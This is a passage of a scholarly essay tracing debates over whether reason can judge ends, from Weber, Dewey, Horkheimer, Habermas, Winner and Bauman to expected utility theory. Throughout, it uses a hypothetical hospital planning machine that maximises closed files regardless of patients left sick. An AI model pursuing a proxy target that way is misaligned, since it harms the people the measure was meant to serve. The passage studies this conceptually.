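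Weber writes that absolute values are always irrational from the *zweckrational* point of view, and that the more absolute the value, the more "irrational" the action, because people who devote themselves unconditionally to goodness, beauty or duty pay less attention to the consequences of what they do. The farmer might ask what the witness hopes to achieve by telling the truth, and she would have no answer that satisfied him. But Weber puts "irrational" in quotation marks. In a footnote that Kalberg translates, he says that a thing is never irrational in itself, only from a particular rational standpoint. For example, a hedonist thinks an ascetic's life is irrational, however methodically the ascetic lives it.

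### Two common misreadings

For Weber, action is value-rational when people have consciously formulated a value and act on it consistently, whether or not the value is good. He includes devotion to a cause "no matter in what it consists". An inquisitor who burns heretics out of conviction and at great personal sacrifice is as value-rational as a nurse who stays with plague patients. Value rationality therefore gives no protection against a bad final goal. It can even make one more harmful, because people who act from absolute conviction do not stop when the consequences get worse.

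Talcott Parsons, the American sociologist who edited the 1947 translation, explains in a note that value-rational people may well consider the efficiency of their means when they have an end to achieve. But they do not weigh that end against others or ask whether it requires too great a sacrifice.

Weber's definition of *zweckrational* action includes finding means, weighing the end against its side effects, and comparing ends with one another. People often mistakenly reduce it to finding means, but it is wider than what philosophers now call instrumental rationality. Weber counts the weighing of ends as part of acting rationally, whereas Hume left it to the passions.

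Weber describes two ways of choosing between conflicting ends. A farmer may decide by an absolute value, such as keeping the land in the family, in which case only his choice of means is instrumentally rational (*zweckrational*). Or he may take his wants as given, rank them by urgency and satisfy them in that order as far as his money goes. He might mend the roof, then buy seed, and go without a new coat. This ranking considers only how urgently he wants each thing, not whether it is worth wanting. Weber's instrumental rationality therefore includes choosing among ends as well as finding means, but it gives reason no authority over final goals.

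Weber is partly to blame for the confusion because, as Parsons observes, he shifts the meaning of both terms as his analysis proceeds. *Zweckrational* comes to refer mainly to the choice of means and of intermediate ends such as money, and "value-rational" to any system of ultimate ends, absolute or not.

### Whether a machine with one fixed goal fits either type

The hospital planner that maximises closed files resembles the value-rational person in one respect, because its end is unconditional. It never weighs closed files against anything else, and would pursue them however many patients were left sick. But the planner chooses a plan only for its predicted result, since its score measures only success, whereas the witness tells the truth even though it will achieve nothing. There is also no reason to think that a simple planning program has convictions or feels commanded to do anything.

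The planner is more like the farmer in that it compares means and predicts their consequences. But a consequence affects its choice only if it changes the number of closed files, and the planner has no other end to compare with that number. The closest match in Weber's text is action directed wholly to achieving ends, without relation to fundamental values, which he calls "essentially only a limiting case". Weber was writing about human beings, who hardly ever act that way.

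The planner also lacks the restraints that go with each kind of human action. People who act on principle may refuse the most effective means, as the witness would refuse to tell one lie even if it made ten other people honest. People who weigh consequences stop when the harm outweighs the gain. Engineers can imitate the second restraint by adding more ends to the objective. If the score is closed files plus recoveries, plan A gets 115, plan B gets 150 and plan C gets 120, so even the strong planner chooses B. But the managers have then done the weighing in advance, by counting one recovery as equal to one closed file, and anything they forgot to include, such as pain, still has no effect on the score.

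Weber's types may not apply to the planner, because they classify action by what it means to the actor. On this reading, only the managers act, and the planner is one of their means. The planner fits easily into the later usage that Parsons describes, with the number of closed files as its ultimate end and the search as its choice of means. But value rationality then no longer requires conviction or indifference to success, the features that made it a distinct type.

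### Formal and substantive rationality

Weber uses another pair of terms for the rationality of whole economies and institutions. An economy is formally rational to the extent that people can, and do, calculate its workings in numbers. It is substantively rational to the extent that it adequately provides some group of people with goods, judged by a given set of ultimate values. Weber allows any values here, and mentions social equality, class hierarchy and the power of a state at war. An economy that seems substantively rational to a general may therefore seem irrational to a socialist.

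Kalberg connects formal rationality with means-end calculation and substantive rationality with value-rational action. The two pairs of terms are not interchangeable, because "means-end" and "value-rational" classify the actions of individuals, while "formal" and "substantive" classify lasting patterns and arrangements. For example, in Kalberg's account of Weber, the Puritans worked methodically and reinvested their money out of religious conviction, which helped to create businesses that run on calculation. Their successors keep the same careful accounts without the faith, because a firm that stopped keeping them would fail.

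Money raises formal rationality by giving people a common unit. Without it, a household cannot add up its grain, wool and two oxen. Weber says such households rely on tradition and rough estimates, which work well enough in familiar conditions but become harder to use after a bad harvest. With prices, an owner can calculate the expected costs and returns of any plan and compare it with the alternatives.

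Prices do not measure need. In his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Parsons explains that producers respond to effective demand, meaning what people can pay for, and that nothing guarantees a distribution of money that meets any particular ethical standard. In a famine, merchants may calculate correctly and send grain to distant buyers while their neighbours starve. Weber notes that authorities have sometimes banned grain sales at such times. A ban may feed the neighbours, but it removes the market prices that merchants need for their calculations. Parsons describes a two-way tension in which the conditions for accurate calculation offend people's moral sentiments, and attempts to satisfy those sentiments interfere with the calculation.

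The hospital managers who count closed files are also choosing what is easy to calculate. Weber's distinction implies that being easy to calculate is no evidence that a measure is the right one, though a convenient measure need not lead people astray.

### An apparatus for any master

Bureaucracy is the administrative counterpart of formal rationality. In *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of *Economy and Society*, Weber describes trained, full-time officials who each have a fixed area of authority within a hierarchy. They work from written files and apply general rules "without regard for persons". Unlike vassals, who were loyal to a lord, these officials are loyal to the purpose of their office.

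That impersonal loyalty lets a bureaucracy pass from one ruler to another, because officials have no personal bond to the ruler who falls. They depend on their posts for a living, and each does a small part of work that only the people at the top can start or stop. The population cannot easily improvise a replacement, so a breakdown would mean chaos. Weber concludes that the mechanism "is easily made to work for anybody who knows how to gain control". An enemy who occupies a country need only replace the top officials. The rest carry on because everyone, above all the enemy, has an interest in their doing so. Bismarck spent years in power making his ministers completely dependent on him. When he resigned, he was surprised that they kept running their offices as if someone had merely replaced a part in a machine.

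Like the hospital planner, a bureaucracy supplies the ability while someone else chooses the ends. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman later drew on this feature of bureaucracy to help explain the Holocaust. But Weber did not believe that officials carry out every order. He says a political master is an amateur compared with trained officials, who increase their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Officials also share an interest in keeping the bureaucracy going. They justify their decisions by "reasons of state", and Weber thinks the bureaucracy's own power interests determine what those reasons require in doubtful cases.

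Rulers could replace a stubborn official with one of the many others hoping for promotion, or set up councils in which experts checked one another. Even so, Frederick's failure suggests a limit to the claim about occupation. Officials who would work for almost any ruler may still resist some orders. An occupier mostly wants them to collect taxes and keep order, which they were doing already. Frederick wanted something new, and his officials had their own views about it.

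### Conviction and responsibility

Bureaucrats need someone to set their ends, and *Politics as a Vocation* (Weber, 1919) describes who is fit to do so. A politician needs passionate devotion to a cause, a feeling of responsibility for it, and enough detachment to look at the facts calmly. The choice of cause is "a matter of faith", and the cause may be national, humanitarian, religious or worldly, but there has to be one. Weber says that someone who seeks power for its own sake may make a strong impression, but that their work "leads nowhere and is senseless".

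Weber then contrasts an ethic of conviction, whose followers do what their principles require and do not hold themselves answerable for the results, with an ethic of responsibility, whose followers answer for the consequences they could have foreseen. He says that a revolutionary trade unionist who is a true believer will be unmoved by a warning that his action will strengthen the reactionaries and bring more oppression on his own class. When things go badly, he will blame the world, other people's stupidity or God's will, whereas a politician who follows the ethic of responsibility allows for ordinary human failings from the start.

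Kalberg equates the ethic of conviction with value-rational devotion to a unified set of values that covers every part of life. The ethic of responsibility and *zweckrational* action both involve considering consequences, but Weber's responsible politician does so on behalf of a cause, which a merchant calculating costs need not have. Weber himself distinguishes this ethic from unprincipled opportunism, just as he distinguishes the ethic of conviction from irresponsibility. He is most moved by mature people who feel the full weight of the consequences and still reach a point where they say, like Luther, that they can do no other. He thinks the two ethics complement each other in such people, but he gives no rule for deciding when to follow which.

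### What people can and cannot argue about

In *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave in Munich in 1917, Weber explains how much he thinks people can argue about the choice of a cause, even if that choice is a matter of faith. He agrees with Tolstoy that people cannot learn from science how to live. Medicine, for instance, presupposes that preserving life and reducing suffering are worthwhile. Doctors may know how to keep a dying man alive while he begs them to stop, but they cannot learn from medicine whether his life is still worth living.

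A scientist can still do a good deal to help people think about their ends. They can show which means an end requires, so that anyone who finds those means unacceptable has to choose between accepting them and giving up the end. They can also predict the side effects, and work out which ultimate values a position is consistent with and which it conflicts with. An analyst could tell the hospital's managers how many fewer patients would recover under plan C. If the managers have said that the hospital exists to cure people, the analyst can add that they cannot consistently choose plan C, and that would be enough to end many disputes.

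On Weber's view, however, no scientist can refute someone who understands all this and consistently holds a different ultimate value. For example, Jesus tells people in the Sermon on the Mount not to resist evil, while under another ethic they must resist it or share responsibility for its victory. Weber thinks that individuals have to choose between these ethics, and he compares ultimate values to gods who will always be at war. He remarks that an engineer usually avoids this difficulty because someone else has already supplied the end.

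Weber wanted scholars to keep their value judgements out of the lecture room, a demand that forms part of "value-freedom", partly because of this view and partly out of fairness. Students had to attend lectures for their careers and could not answer back, so he thought a professor who preached politics to them was exploiting his position. The professor should instead make them face facts that are inconvenient for their own party. Weber thought that claiming to "let the facts speak for themselves" was the most unfair way to promote a political position. He accepted that scholars have values. All science presupposes that its results are worth knowing, which it cannot prove, and he admitted that he could not demonstrate scientifically what a teacher's duty is.

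Weber's position is close to the evaluative reading of the neutrality claim, that reason cannot rank final goals. But a limit on science is not necessarily a limit on reason, and Kant would have said that practical reason can rank final goals even though science cannot. Weber also makes the stronger but less well-supported claim that ultimate values are irreconcilable. He observes that something can be beautiful without being good, and true without being either. This is a reason to expect conflicts between beauty, goodness and truth, but it does not follow that every way of settling such a conflict is equally reasonable. For example, it is hard to believe that burning down an occupied house to enjoy the colour of the flames is as reasonable as sparing the people inside.

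Some readers have taken Weber for an admirer of calculation because he analysed it so closely and declined to rank ultimate values. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse argued that Weber equated the formal rationality of capitalism with reason itself. Kalberg replies that Marcuse confuses describing a development with approving of it, and that for Weber even a perfect technical improvement does not count as progress in values. Brubaker, in *The Limits of Rationality*, calls Weber's moral response to modern rationalism deeply ambivalent. Weber thought that industrial societies could not do without bureaucracy, and he described the typical official as a small cog in a machine that never stops.

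## Critics of purely instrumental reason, 1939–1989

Weber held that people must choose their ultimate values for themselves and that no science can correct the choice. Several philosophers and social scientists of the next two generations objected. Some thought this misdescribed how people reason about ends, while others thought it fit modern life and regretted that it did.

### Dewey on changing one's mind about ends

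The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) argued in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that people do not first settle on an end and then look for the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates his view with someone walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She could cross on a log, but the only one long enough is narrow at the end, she has bad balance, and a fall would injure her seriously. A hungry-looking bear is also on the other side. She decides that she doesn't much want to go to the lake. Her end changed in value to her when she learned what reaching it would take and what would happen next.

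Dewey concludes that it is irrational to treat an end as fixed before investigating the drawbacks of the means and the consequences of achieving it. On this view, the hospital's managers were already reasoning badly when they made closed files their target without asking what a plan that closed every file would do to the patients.

Dewey also thinks people have to work out how much each thing matters in the situation they face, rather than add up values they have already fixed. A man who usually buys cheap, durable suits may need one for interviews that could get him a much better-paid job. He may decide that style matters more than price this time, or that durability hardly matters because he will wear the suit once. Dewey thinks he can't rely on his old weights, because they suited a different life. A value judgement is therefore like a hypothesis. It predicts that people will value the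 results of acting on it, and they can test it by doing so.

The usual objection is that every such revision relies on another end. The walker gives up the lake because she wants to stay uninjured, and the man pays for style because he wants the job. So it seems that deliberation must either stop at an end the person cannot assess or go on for ever. Dewey accepts that on any one occasion it stops at something the person simply holds dear, but replies that the person can examine that attachment on another occasion.

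This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people have a permanent list of final goals. It works less well against someone whose bad ends are consistent with each other. A secure tyrant who enjoys cruelty could study the consequences of his acts and like all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey identifies the good with what people of foresight and wide sympathies desire. But the tyrant already has foresight, and Dewey's method gives him no obvious reason to acquire wide sympathies.

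### Horkheimer's two kinds of reason

Max Horkheimer (1895–1973), who helped found the Frankfurt School of social theory, distinguishes two conceptions of reason in *Eclipse of Reason* (1947). Subjective reason is the ability to calculate probabilities and fit means to a given end. People who reason this way judge ends, if at all, only by whether they serve somebody's interests. Objective reason is an order in the world itself, which includes the proper aims of human life and by which people can judge how reasonably someone lives. Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists all believed in such an order. They thought calculation was only a small part of reason.

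Horkheimer describes how subjective reason, once the smaller part of reason, took over. Critical thinkers discredited myths by showing that people had invented them, and their successors eventually did the same to justice, equality and tolerance. People still pursue these ideals, but saying that freedom is better than oppression has come to sound as empty as saying that red is more beautiful than blue. Horkheimer places Weber on the side of subjective reason.

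Horkheimer worried most about the political consequence. Many people had accepted human rights because they were useful for controlling governments and keeping the peace. But if powerful economic groups find a dictatorship more useful, someone who has only subjective reason can warn them that the plan may backfire. When the plan has a real chance of success, he says, "they would simply be foolish not to take it". In an essay on the same theme, he remarks that reason in this sense is as indispensable to modern warfare as it has always been to business.

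Horkheimer's argument shows what people lose if there is no objective reason, but not that objective reason exists. It may be true that nobody can prove to a dictator that dictatorship is wrong, even if that is terrible. Horkheimer did not want to return to medieval philosophy, and he criticised contemporaries who tried to revive it.

Horkheimer is also unfair to Bertrand Russell, who denied that ethical judgements can be true in the way factual ones can, but said that he would still see horrible things as horrible. Horkheimer replies that a consistent Russell would have to call the evil he sees an illusion. But someone can loathe torture and spend their life fighting it without believing that their loathing matches some further fact, though they can no longer claim that a contented torturer has made a mistake in reasoning.

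Belief in an objective order has done little to protect people. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature, and the Nazi leaders believed in a natural hierarchy of races.

Horkheimer's prediction that subjective reason would become unfit even for its own formal tasks has also held up badly. He compares it to a razor blade sharpened so often that it has become too thin. Science and engineering since 1947 have shown little sign of such a decline.

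### Habermas on reaching agreement

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), who succeeded Horkheimer as professor in Frankfurt, looked for a standard in conversation rather than in the order of the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, his early work distinguished between choosing efficient means and coordinating through norms people agree on. His two-volume *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) developed the second idea into an account of rationality that does not start from a lone individual with a goal.

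Suppose a hospital director wants the nurses to carry out plan C. The director could threaten them, offer a bonus or hide the figures. Habermas calls this strategic action, because it treats the nurses' responses as one more thing to predict and influence. The director could instead explain the plan and try to convince the nurses, accepting that they may change the director's mind. Habermas calls this communicative action. A nurse can then question whether the plan would close 100 files, whether it is right to discharge sick people, and whether the director means what he says. Habermas thinks that speakers implicitly claim truth, rightness and sincerity whenever they try to reach an understanding, and that they owe each other reasons if anyone challenges these claims. Because these claims include rightness, the nurses can dispute the hospital's ends as well as its means.

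Real discussions are often unfair, so Habermas measures them against an "ideal speech situation". EBSCO's *Habermas and Communicative Actions* describes this as a setting in which people take part freely and as equals, and the strongest argument prevails without coercion.

Habermas used the distinction to correct his predecessors. According to a summary of *The Theory of Communicative Action*, he thought Weber, Horkheimer and Horkheimer's colleague Theodor Adorno had confused the rationality of systems with the rationality of actions. Markets and administrations coordinate millions of people through money and power, and a buyer and a seller need not agree about anything except the price. Habermas objected to these systems only when they took over parts of life that depend on shared understanding, such as bringing up children, a process he called colonisation. On this account, modern societies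 use instrumental reason in the wrong places, but they still have another kind of reason with which to criticise it.

Habermas's argument is weakest against someone who won't join the discussion. He claims that anyone who argues seriously is already committed to giving reasons and listening to them. A director who threatens his nurses has not argued, so he has not broken that commitment. He might also learn to argue purely as a technique, giving excellent reasons only because they get him what he wants. And people who discuss a matter fairly can still agree on something false or cruel, which suggests that agreement is not what makes an answer right. Habermas can reply that nobody has a better way of finding out what is right than more and fairer discussion. That is plausible, but it makes agreement a test of good ends only for people who already want to justify themselves to others.

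### Winner on whether tools are neutral

The American political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that some technologies favour particular distributions of power whatever their users intend. He was disputing the common claim that a technology is neutral and that only its users make it good or bad.

One of Winner's examples is a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. It cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner did not think anybody had plotted this. He also argued that a few technologies practically require a certain kind of authority. A country that keeps atomic bombs needs a strict chain of command over them, even if it is otherwise democratic.

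Winner's best-known example differs because it depends on what a designer intended. Robert Moses, who built much of modern New York, supposedly made the bridges over his Long Island parkways too low for buses to keep poor and Black people away from Jones Beach. Joerges's *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) traced the story to two conversations in Robert Caro's biography of Moses. One was with an engineer who had worked for Moses. The other was with a planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick almost half a century after the event and found it eleven feet high at the kerb. Joerges points out that American parkways generally banned buses and lorries anyway, and that Long Island had a railway and many ordinary roads. Moses wrote in 1951 that the 80-cent fare was keeping low-income families away.

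Later measurements partly support Caro. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that the historian Thomas Campanella compared 20 bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time, and found that Moses's had substantially lower clearances. This makes the intention more believable, but it does not show that the bridges had much effect, since a ban already kept buses off the parkways. Caro also wrote, in a passage that NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* reproduces, that Black groups who chartered buses found it very hard to get the permits they needed to enter state parks. But an official could have changed that rule quickly, whereas raising 200 bridges would have been very expensive.

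The harvester is better evidence for Winner's claim, but its effects also depended on who owned the land and who could borrow money. If small growers had shared machines through a cooperative, more of them might have stayed in business. So Winner's examples mostly show that a tool makes some arrangements easier under particular conditions.

### Bauman and the Holocaust

The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argued in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989) that modern civilisation was a necessary but not sufficient condition for the murder of Europe's Jews, which he did not see as a relapse into barbarism. Weber had observed that a bureaucracy will work for anyone who controls it, and Bauman tried to explain how it gets decent people to cooperate. Officials answer to a superior for doing their own small task well, and know the victims only as figures on paper. A clerk could correctly prepare a bill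 for transporting them without hating anyone. Raul Hilberg, a historian whose research Bauman relied on, found that the German railways charged the SS the third-class fare for deportees, with half fares for children under ten and a group discount for 400 people or more.

Bauman also used the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which volunteers believed they were giving a man increasingly severe electric shocks. When the man was in another room, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest voltage. When they had to press his hand onto the shock plate, only 12 of 40 did. When someone else worked the switch and the volunteer only helped to run the session, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. The results fit Bauman's claim that distance and divided labour weaken moral restraint, but an hour-long laboratory experiment is a poor model of a genocide carried out over years.

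Bauman thought the choice of victims came from the aims of antisemitic leaders, who wanted to redesign society by removing people as a gardener removes weeds, and not from considerations of efficiency. His dispute with historians is about how far down the hierarchy that conviction went and how much of the killing resembled office work.

Much of the killing in the Holocaust happened face to face. The Germans and their local helpers shot as many as two million Jews, often close to their homes. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) follows a battalion of about 500 policemen, most of them middle-aged, whose commander ordered them to kill the Jews of Józefów in Poland in July 1942. The commander wept, and offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. Others dropped out once the shooting started, but most of the men assigned to the firing squads kept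 killing at point-blank range. Bauman believed that physical closeness awakens a sense of responsibility for other people, but in this battalion it stopped only a minority.

Browning emphasised conformity and the fear of looking weak. Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and blamed a murderous antisemitism that he thought ordinary Germans shared. Many historians found that explanation too simple, but evidence of conviction among the organisers is strong. Michael Wildt's *An Uncompromising Generation* describes the leaders of the SS security headquarters as young, highly educated and committed Nazis, many of whom left their desks to command killing units in the east.

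Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations, became the standard example of the unthinking functionary. At his trial in 1961 he said that he had only followed orders, and the philosopher Hannah Arendt concluded in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) that he was thoughtless and had hardly any motive beyond his career. David Cesarani's biography (2004) and Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011) show a much more committed man. In recorded conversations in Argentina in 1957, Eichmann said he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews they had counted. He was talking to sympathisers and may have been boasting, but his conduct in Hungary also suggests commitment. The country's regent stopped the deportations in July 1944, which would have given an official who cared only about procedure a good excuse to stop. Eichmann instead kept the leaders of Budapest's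 Jewish council in his office for a day so that they could not raise the alarm while his men sent off another train.

Bauman's account of the Holocaust fails for many of the organisers and explains too little about the men who did the shooting. It fits the railway clerks and others whose cooperation the organisers needed better. The apparatus probably worked as well as it did because zealots ran it and much of the staff didn't ask what it was for.

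### Where the critics part from the neutrality claim

Dewey, Horkheimer and Habermas all reject the evaluative reading, on which reason cannot rank final goals. Dewey would rank them by investigating what it is like to live with their consequences, and Habermas would rank them by what people could agree to in fair discussion. Horkheimer is less definite about the method, but he thinks a society that has given up on ranking final goals by reason has lost most of what reason was for.

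These criticisms do not count against the possibility reading. Dewey might refuse to call the strong hospital planner intelligent, since it never reconsiders closed files, but the planner would still find plan C. Horkheimer and Bauman rely on the possibility reading. Horkheimer complains that subjective reason serves any endeavour, good or bad, and Bauman's officials are frightening because their competence did not depend on the purpose it served.

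Winner comes closest to attacking the practical reading, on which a capable agent is equally easy to build whatever its goal. He writes about tools and institutions, but if some machines favour large farms or strict hierarchies, the available means will affect which aims are easy to pursue. Bauman gives a reason to expect this bias to favour bad aims. An organisation that trains its staff to think only about their own tasks removes objections that a plan would otherwise meet, which helps cruel plans more than kind ones because cruel plans would meet more objections.

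## Decision theory and the dispute over whether reason can judge ends, 1926–2011

While Dewey and Horkheimer wanted reason to do more than find means, a few mathematicians and economists were formalising the choice of means. Their expected utility theory sets out how to choose when the outcomes of the options are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. The theory takes the agent's ends as given, and philosophers have argued ever since about whether a theory of rationality can leave ends unjudged.

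### Measuring wants with gambles

Hume and Kant mostly discussed people who have one end and know how to reach it. But a patient with a bad back may have to decide whether to take a drug that will probably help but might damage her kidneys. The right choice depends on how likely each result is and how much she cares about her back compared with her kidneys.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, worked out how to measure the strength of a person's preferences from the gambles they would accept in *Truth and Probability*, which he wrote in 1926. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holidays. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She can choose either a certain trip to Bangkok or a lottery that sends her to Cardiff or Amsterdam. If she stops minding which she gets once the chance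 of Cardiff reaches three in four, Bangkok scores 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer, and the numbers 1, 4 and 5 would do just as well. The numbers therefore can't be used to compare people. A second traveller might have the same scores as the first even if she finds all three cities dull and the first loves Cardiff.

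The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first outcome, u₁ is its utility, and so on. Under the theory, a person should choose the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. She assigns 0 to getting wet, 5 to carrying an umbrella and 10 to staying dry without one. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. Another walker ranks the outcomes in the same order but scores them 2, 4 and 8. For him, taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 4.4, so he should leave it. The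 right choice therefore depends on how strongly people prefer one outcome to another, as well as on how they rank them.

### The four axioms and the theorem

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason for choosing by taking averages. They began with preferences between lotteries and asked which preferences fit the formula. The usual modern statement of their answer has four conditions, or axioms.

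| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them | Having no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach sixty |
| Transitivity | If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A | Preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A |
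| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing to take any risk of death, however small, to gain ten dollars |
| Independence | If B is at least as good as A, it remains so when each is a prize in a lottery with the same odds and the same alternative prize | The choices in Allais's example, below |

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that having consistent preferences and preferring effective means look like two separate demands, but theorems of this kind make them appear to be one.

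The theorem describes an agent's preferences from outside, so a person can satisfy the axioms without calculating anything. Several philosophers have objected that someone who can be described as maximising expected utility may not actually be doing so, since the same preferences also fit descriptions in which the person has odd beliefs and maximises something else.

The axioms are more open to dispute than they look. Continuity seems wrong to people who believe they would never risk their lives for ten dollars, although the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, at some risk of being hit by a car. In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais found a problem with independence that is harder to dismiss. In one version, the prize depends on which of 100 numbered tickets is drawn. Many people would take a certain $2,400 over a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500,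 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Yet they would also take 33 tickets that pay $2,500 over 34 that pay $2,400, when all the other tickets pay nothing. The second choice is the first with $2,400 removed from the same 66 tickets in both options. The independence axiom implies that this change should not affect which option they prefer, but many people who see this still stand by both choices.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the agent knows the odds, but a mountaineer watching the clouds has only her own opinion about the weather. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage handled her case by deriving probabilities, as well as utilities, from preferences. If she would rather stake a prize on a dry afternoon than on a wet one, she thinks a dry afternoon more likely. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey his axioms acts as if she had one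 definite set of probabilities and a utility function. His proof requires her to have preferences even about acts nobody could perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an act that would bring total bliss to everyone even if a meteor had wiped out the human race.

### The money pump

The best-known argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can be led to spend money and gain nothing. Suppose a collector prefers painting A to painting B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay 1 for each swap to a painting she prefers. She owns A and pays a dealer 1 to swap it for C. She then pays 1 to swap C for B, and another 1 to swap B for A. She now has A again but is 3 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the same trades.

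The collector has done badly by her own standards, because she would rather have A and the 3. We can see this without judging the paintings. The argument would work just as well if A, B and C were three ways of torturing a prisoner, and it would show only that the torturer should make his preferences consistent.

The argument has a gap, since a collector who sees the dealer's plan can refuse the first swap. Circular preferences can also seem reasonable in some cases. Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man wired to a machine with settings from 0 to 1,000, each giving a slightly stronger shock. He gets $10,000 for every step up and can never go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he prefers each step to staying put. At setting 1,000 he is in such agony that he would give back all the money to return to 0. A defender of transitivity can reply that some steps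 must make the pain worse even if he doesn't notice, because a thousand steps that added nothing would leave him comfortable. The arithmetic seems right to me, but it gives the man little help in deciding where to stop.

### A pattern without a content

A doctor who wants as many patients as possible to recover could have preferences that satisfy all four axioms. A second doctor with exactly the opposite preferences would then satisfy them too. His preferences are complete because he still ranks every pair of lotteries, and transitive because a reversed ranking is still a ranking. Continuity holds because any two lotteries that the first doctor finds equally good are also equally good to the second. Independence holds because both of the comparisons it links are reversed. The only change in the formula is a minus sign in front of every utility.

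The murderous doctor therefore passes every test that the good one passes. The same is true of someone with any other aim, because choosing by the formula produces preferences that satisfy the axioms, whatever numbers the person assigns to outcomes. The aim need not be selfish, and a parent who would rather die than lose a child can satisfy the axioms fully.

This is a proof about four axioms, and reason might require other things as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the theory a "minimal account of rationality", which leaves aside which desires are appropriate. But several influential social scientists thought that reason, or at least their own subject, had no further role. The British economist Lionel Robbins wrote in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that economics is "entirely neutral between ends". He was marking the limits of a discipline,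 much as Weber had, and an economist can accept those limits while believing that philosophers or priests know which ends are good.

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, called reason itself "a gun for hire" that will serve good goals or bad ones in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983). In the surrounding sentences, quoted in Smus's *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon*, he describes reason as "wholly instrumental" and says it can at best show people how to get where they are going. Simon did not think that people maximise expected utility. He called that the Olympian model, because only a god could list every alternative and attach probabilities to every future. People attend to one or two problems at a time and choose among the few options they think of. Simon held that reason is neutral between ends even though he rejected the mathematics of expected utility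 as a description of how people think, so the view does not depend on that mathematics.

Simon also proposed an exercise, reproduced in IWP Books' *An Exercise for Sharpening One's Thinking* (2022), in which the reader analyses Hitler's *Mein Kampf* as if preparing for a debate. Most people will reject many of the book's supposed facts, especially those about Jews and the causes of Europe's economic troubles. Simon thought that factual errors alone would not explain readers' outrage, because the book's aims also disregard the welfare of almost everyone who isn't German. In his view, better reasoning from those aims would not have added concern for those people.

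The economist Amartya Sen found this conception of reason too narrow. In *Rationality and Freedom* (2002) he imagines a man cutting off his toes with a blunt knife. An adviser who cares only about means recommends a sharper one. Sen thinks rationality requires people to subject their objectives and values, as well as their actions, to reasoned scrutiny.

An instrumentalist can fairly answer that the adviser is incompetent. Almost any man also wants to walk and to avoid pain, and a competent adviser would have mentioned this. The example counts against instrumentalism only if the man has thought about the pain and the limp and still wants to go ahead. In that case the adviser can offer him only the knife, while Sen would keep questioning him, though Sen doesn't guarantee that the man will run out of answers.

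### Whether the axioms exclude anything

The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers the Alps to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing. These preferences seem circular, but Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the Alps are different outcomes, and that he ranks the second lower.

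Many people would accept Maurice's defence, but anyone accused of breaking the axioms can defend themselves the same way. Allais's subjects can say that winning nothing after refusing a certain $2,400 is worse than ordinary bad luck. The collector can say that owning A after owning B is different from owning A after owning C. If people may divide outcomes as finely as they like, no pattern of choices breaks the axioms, and the theory can no longer separate rational from irrational choice.

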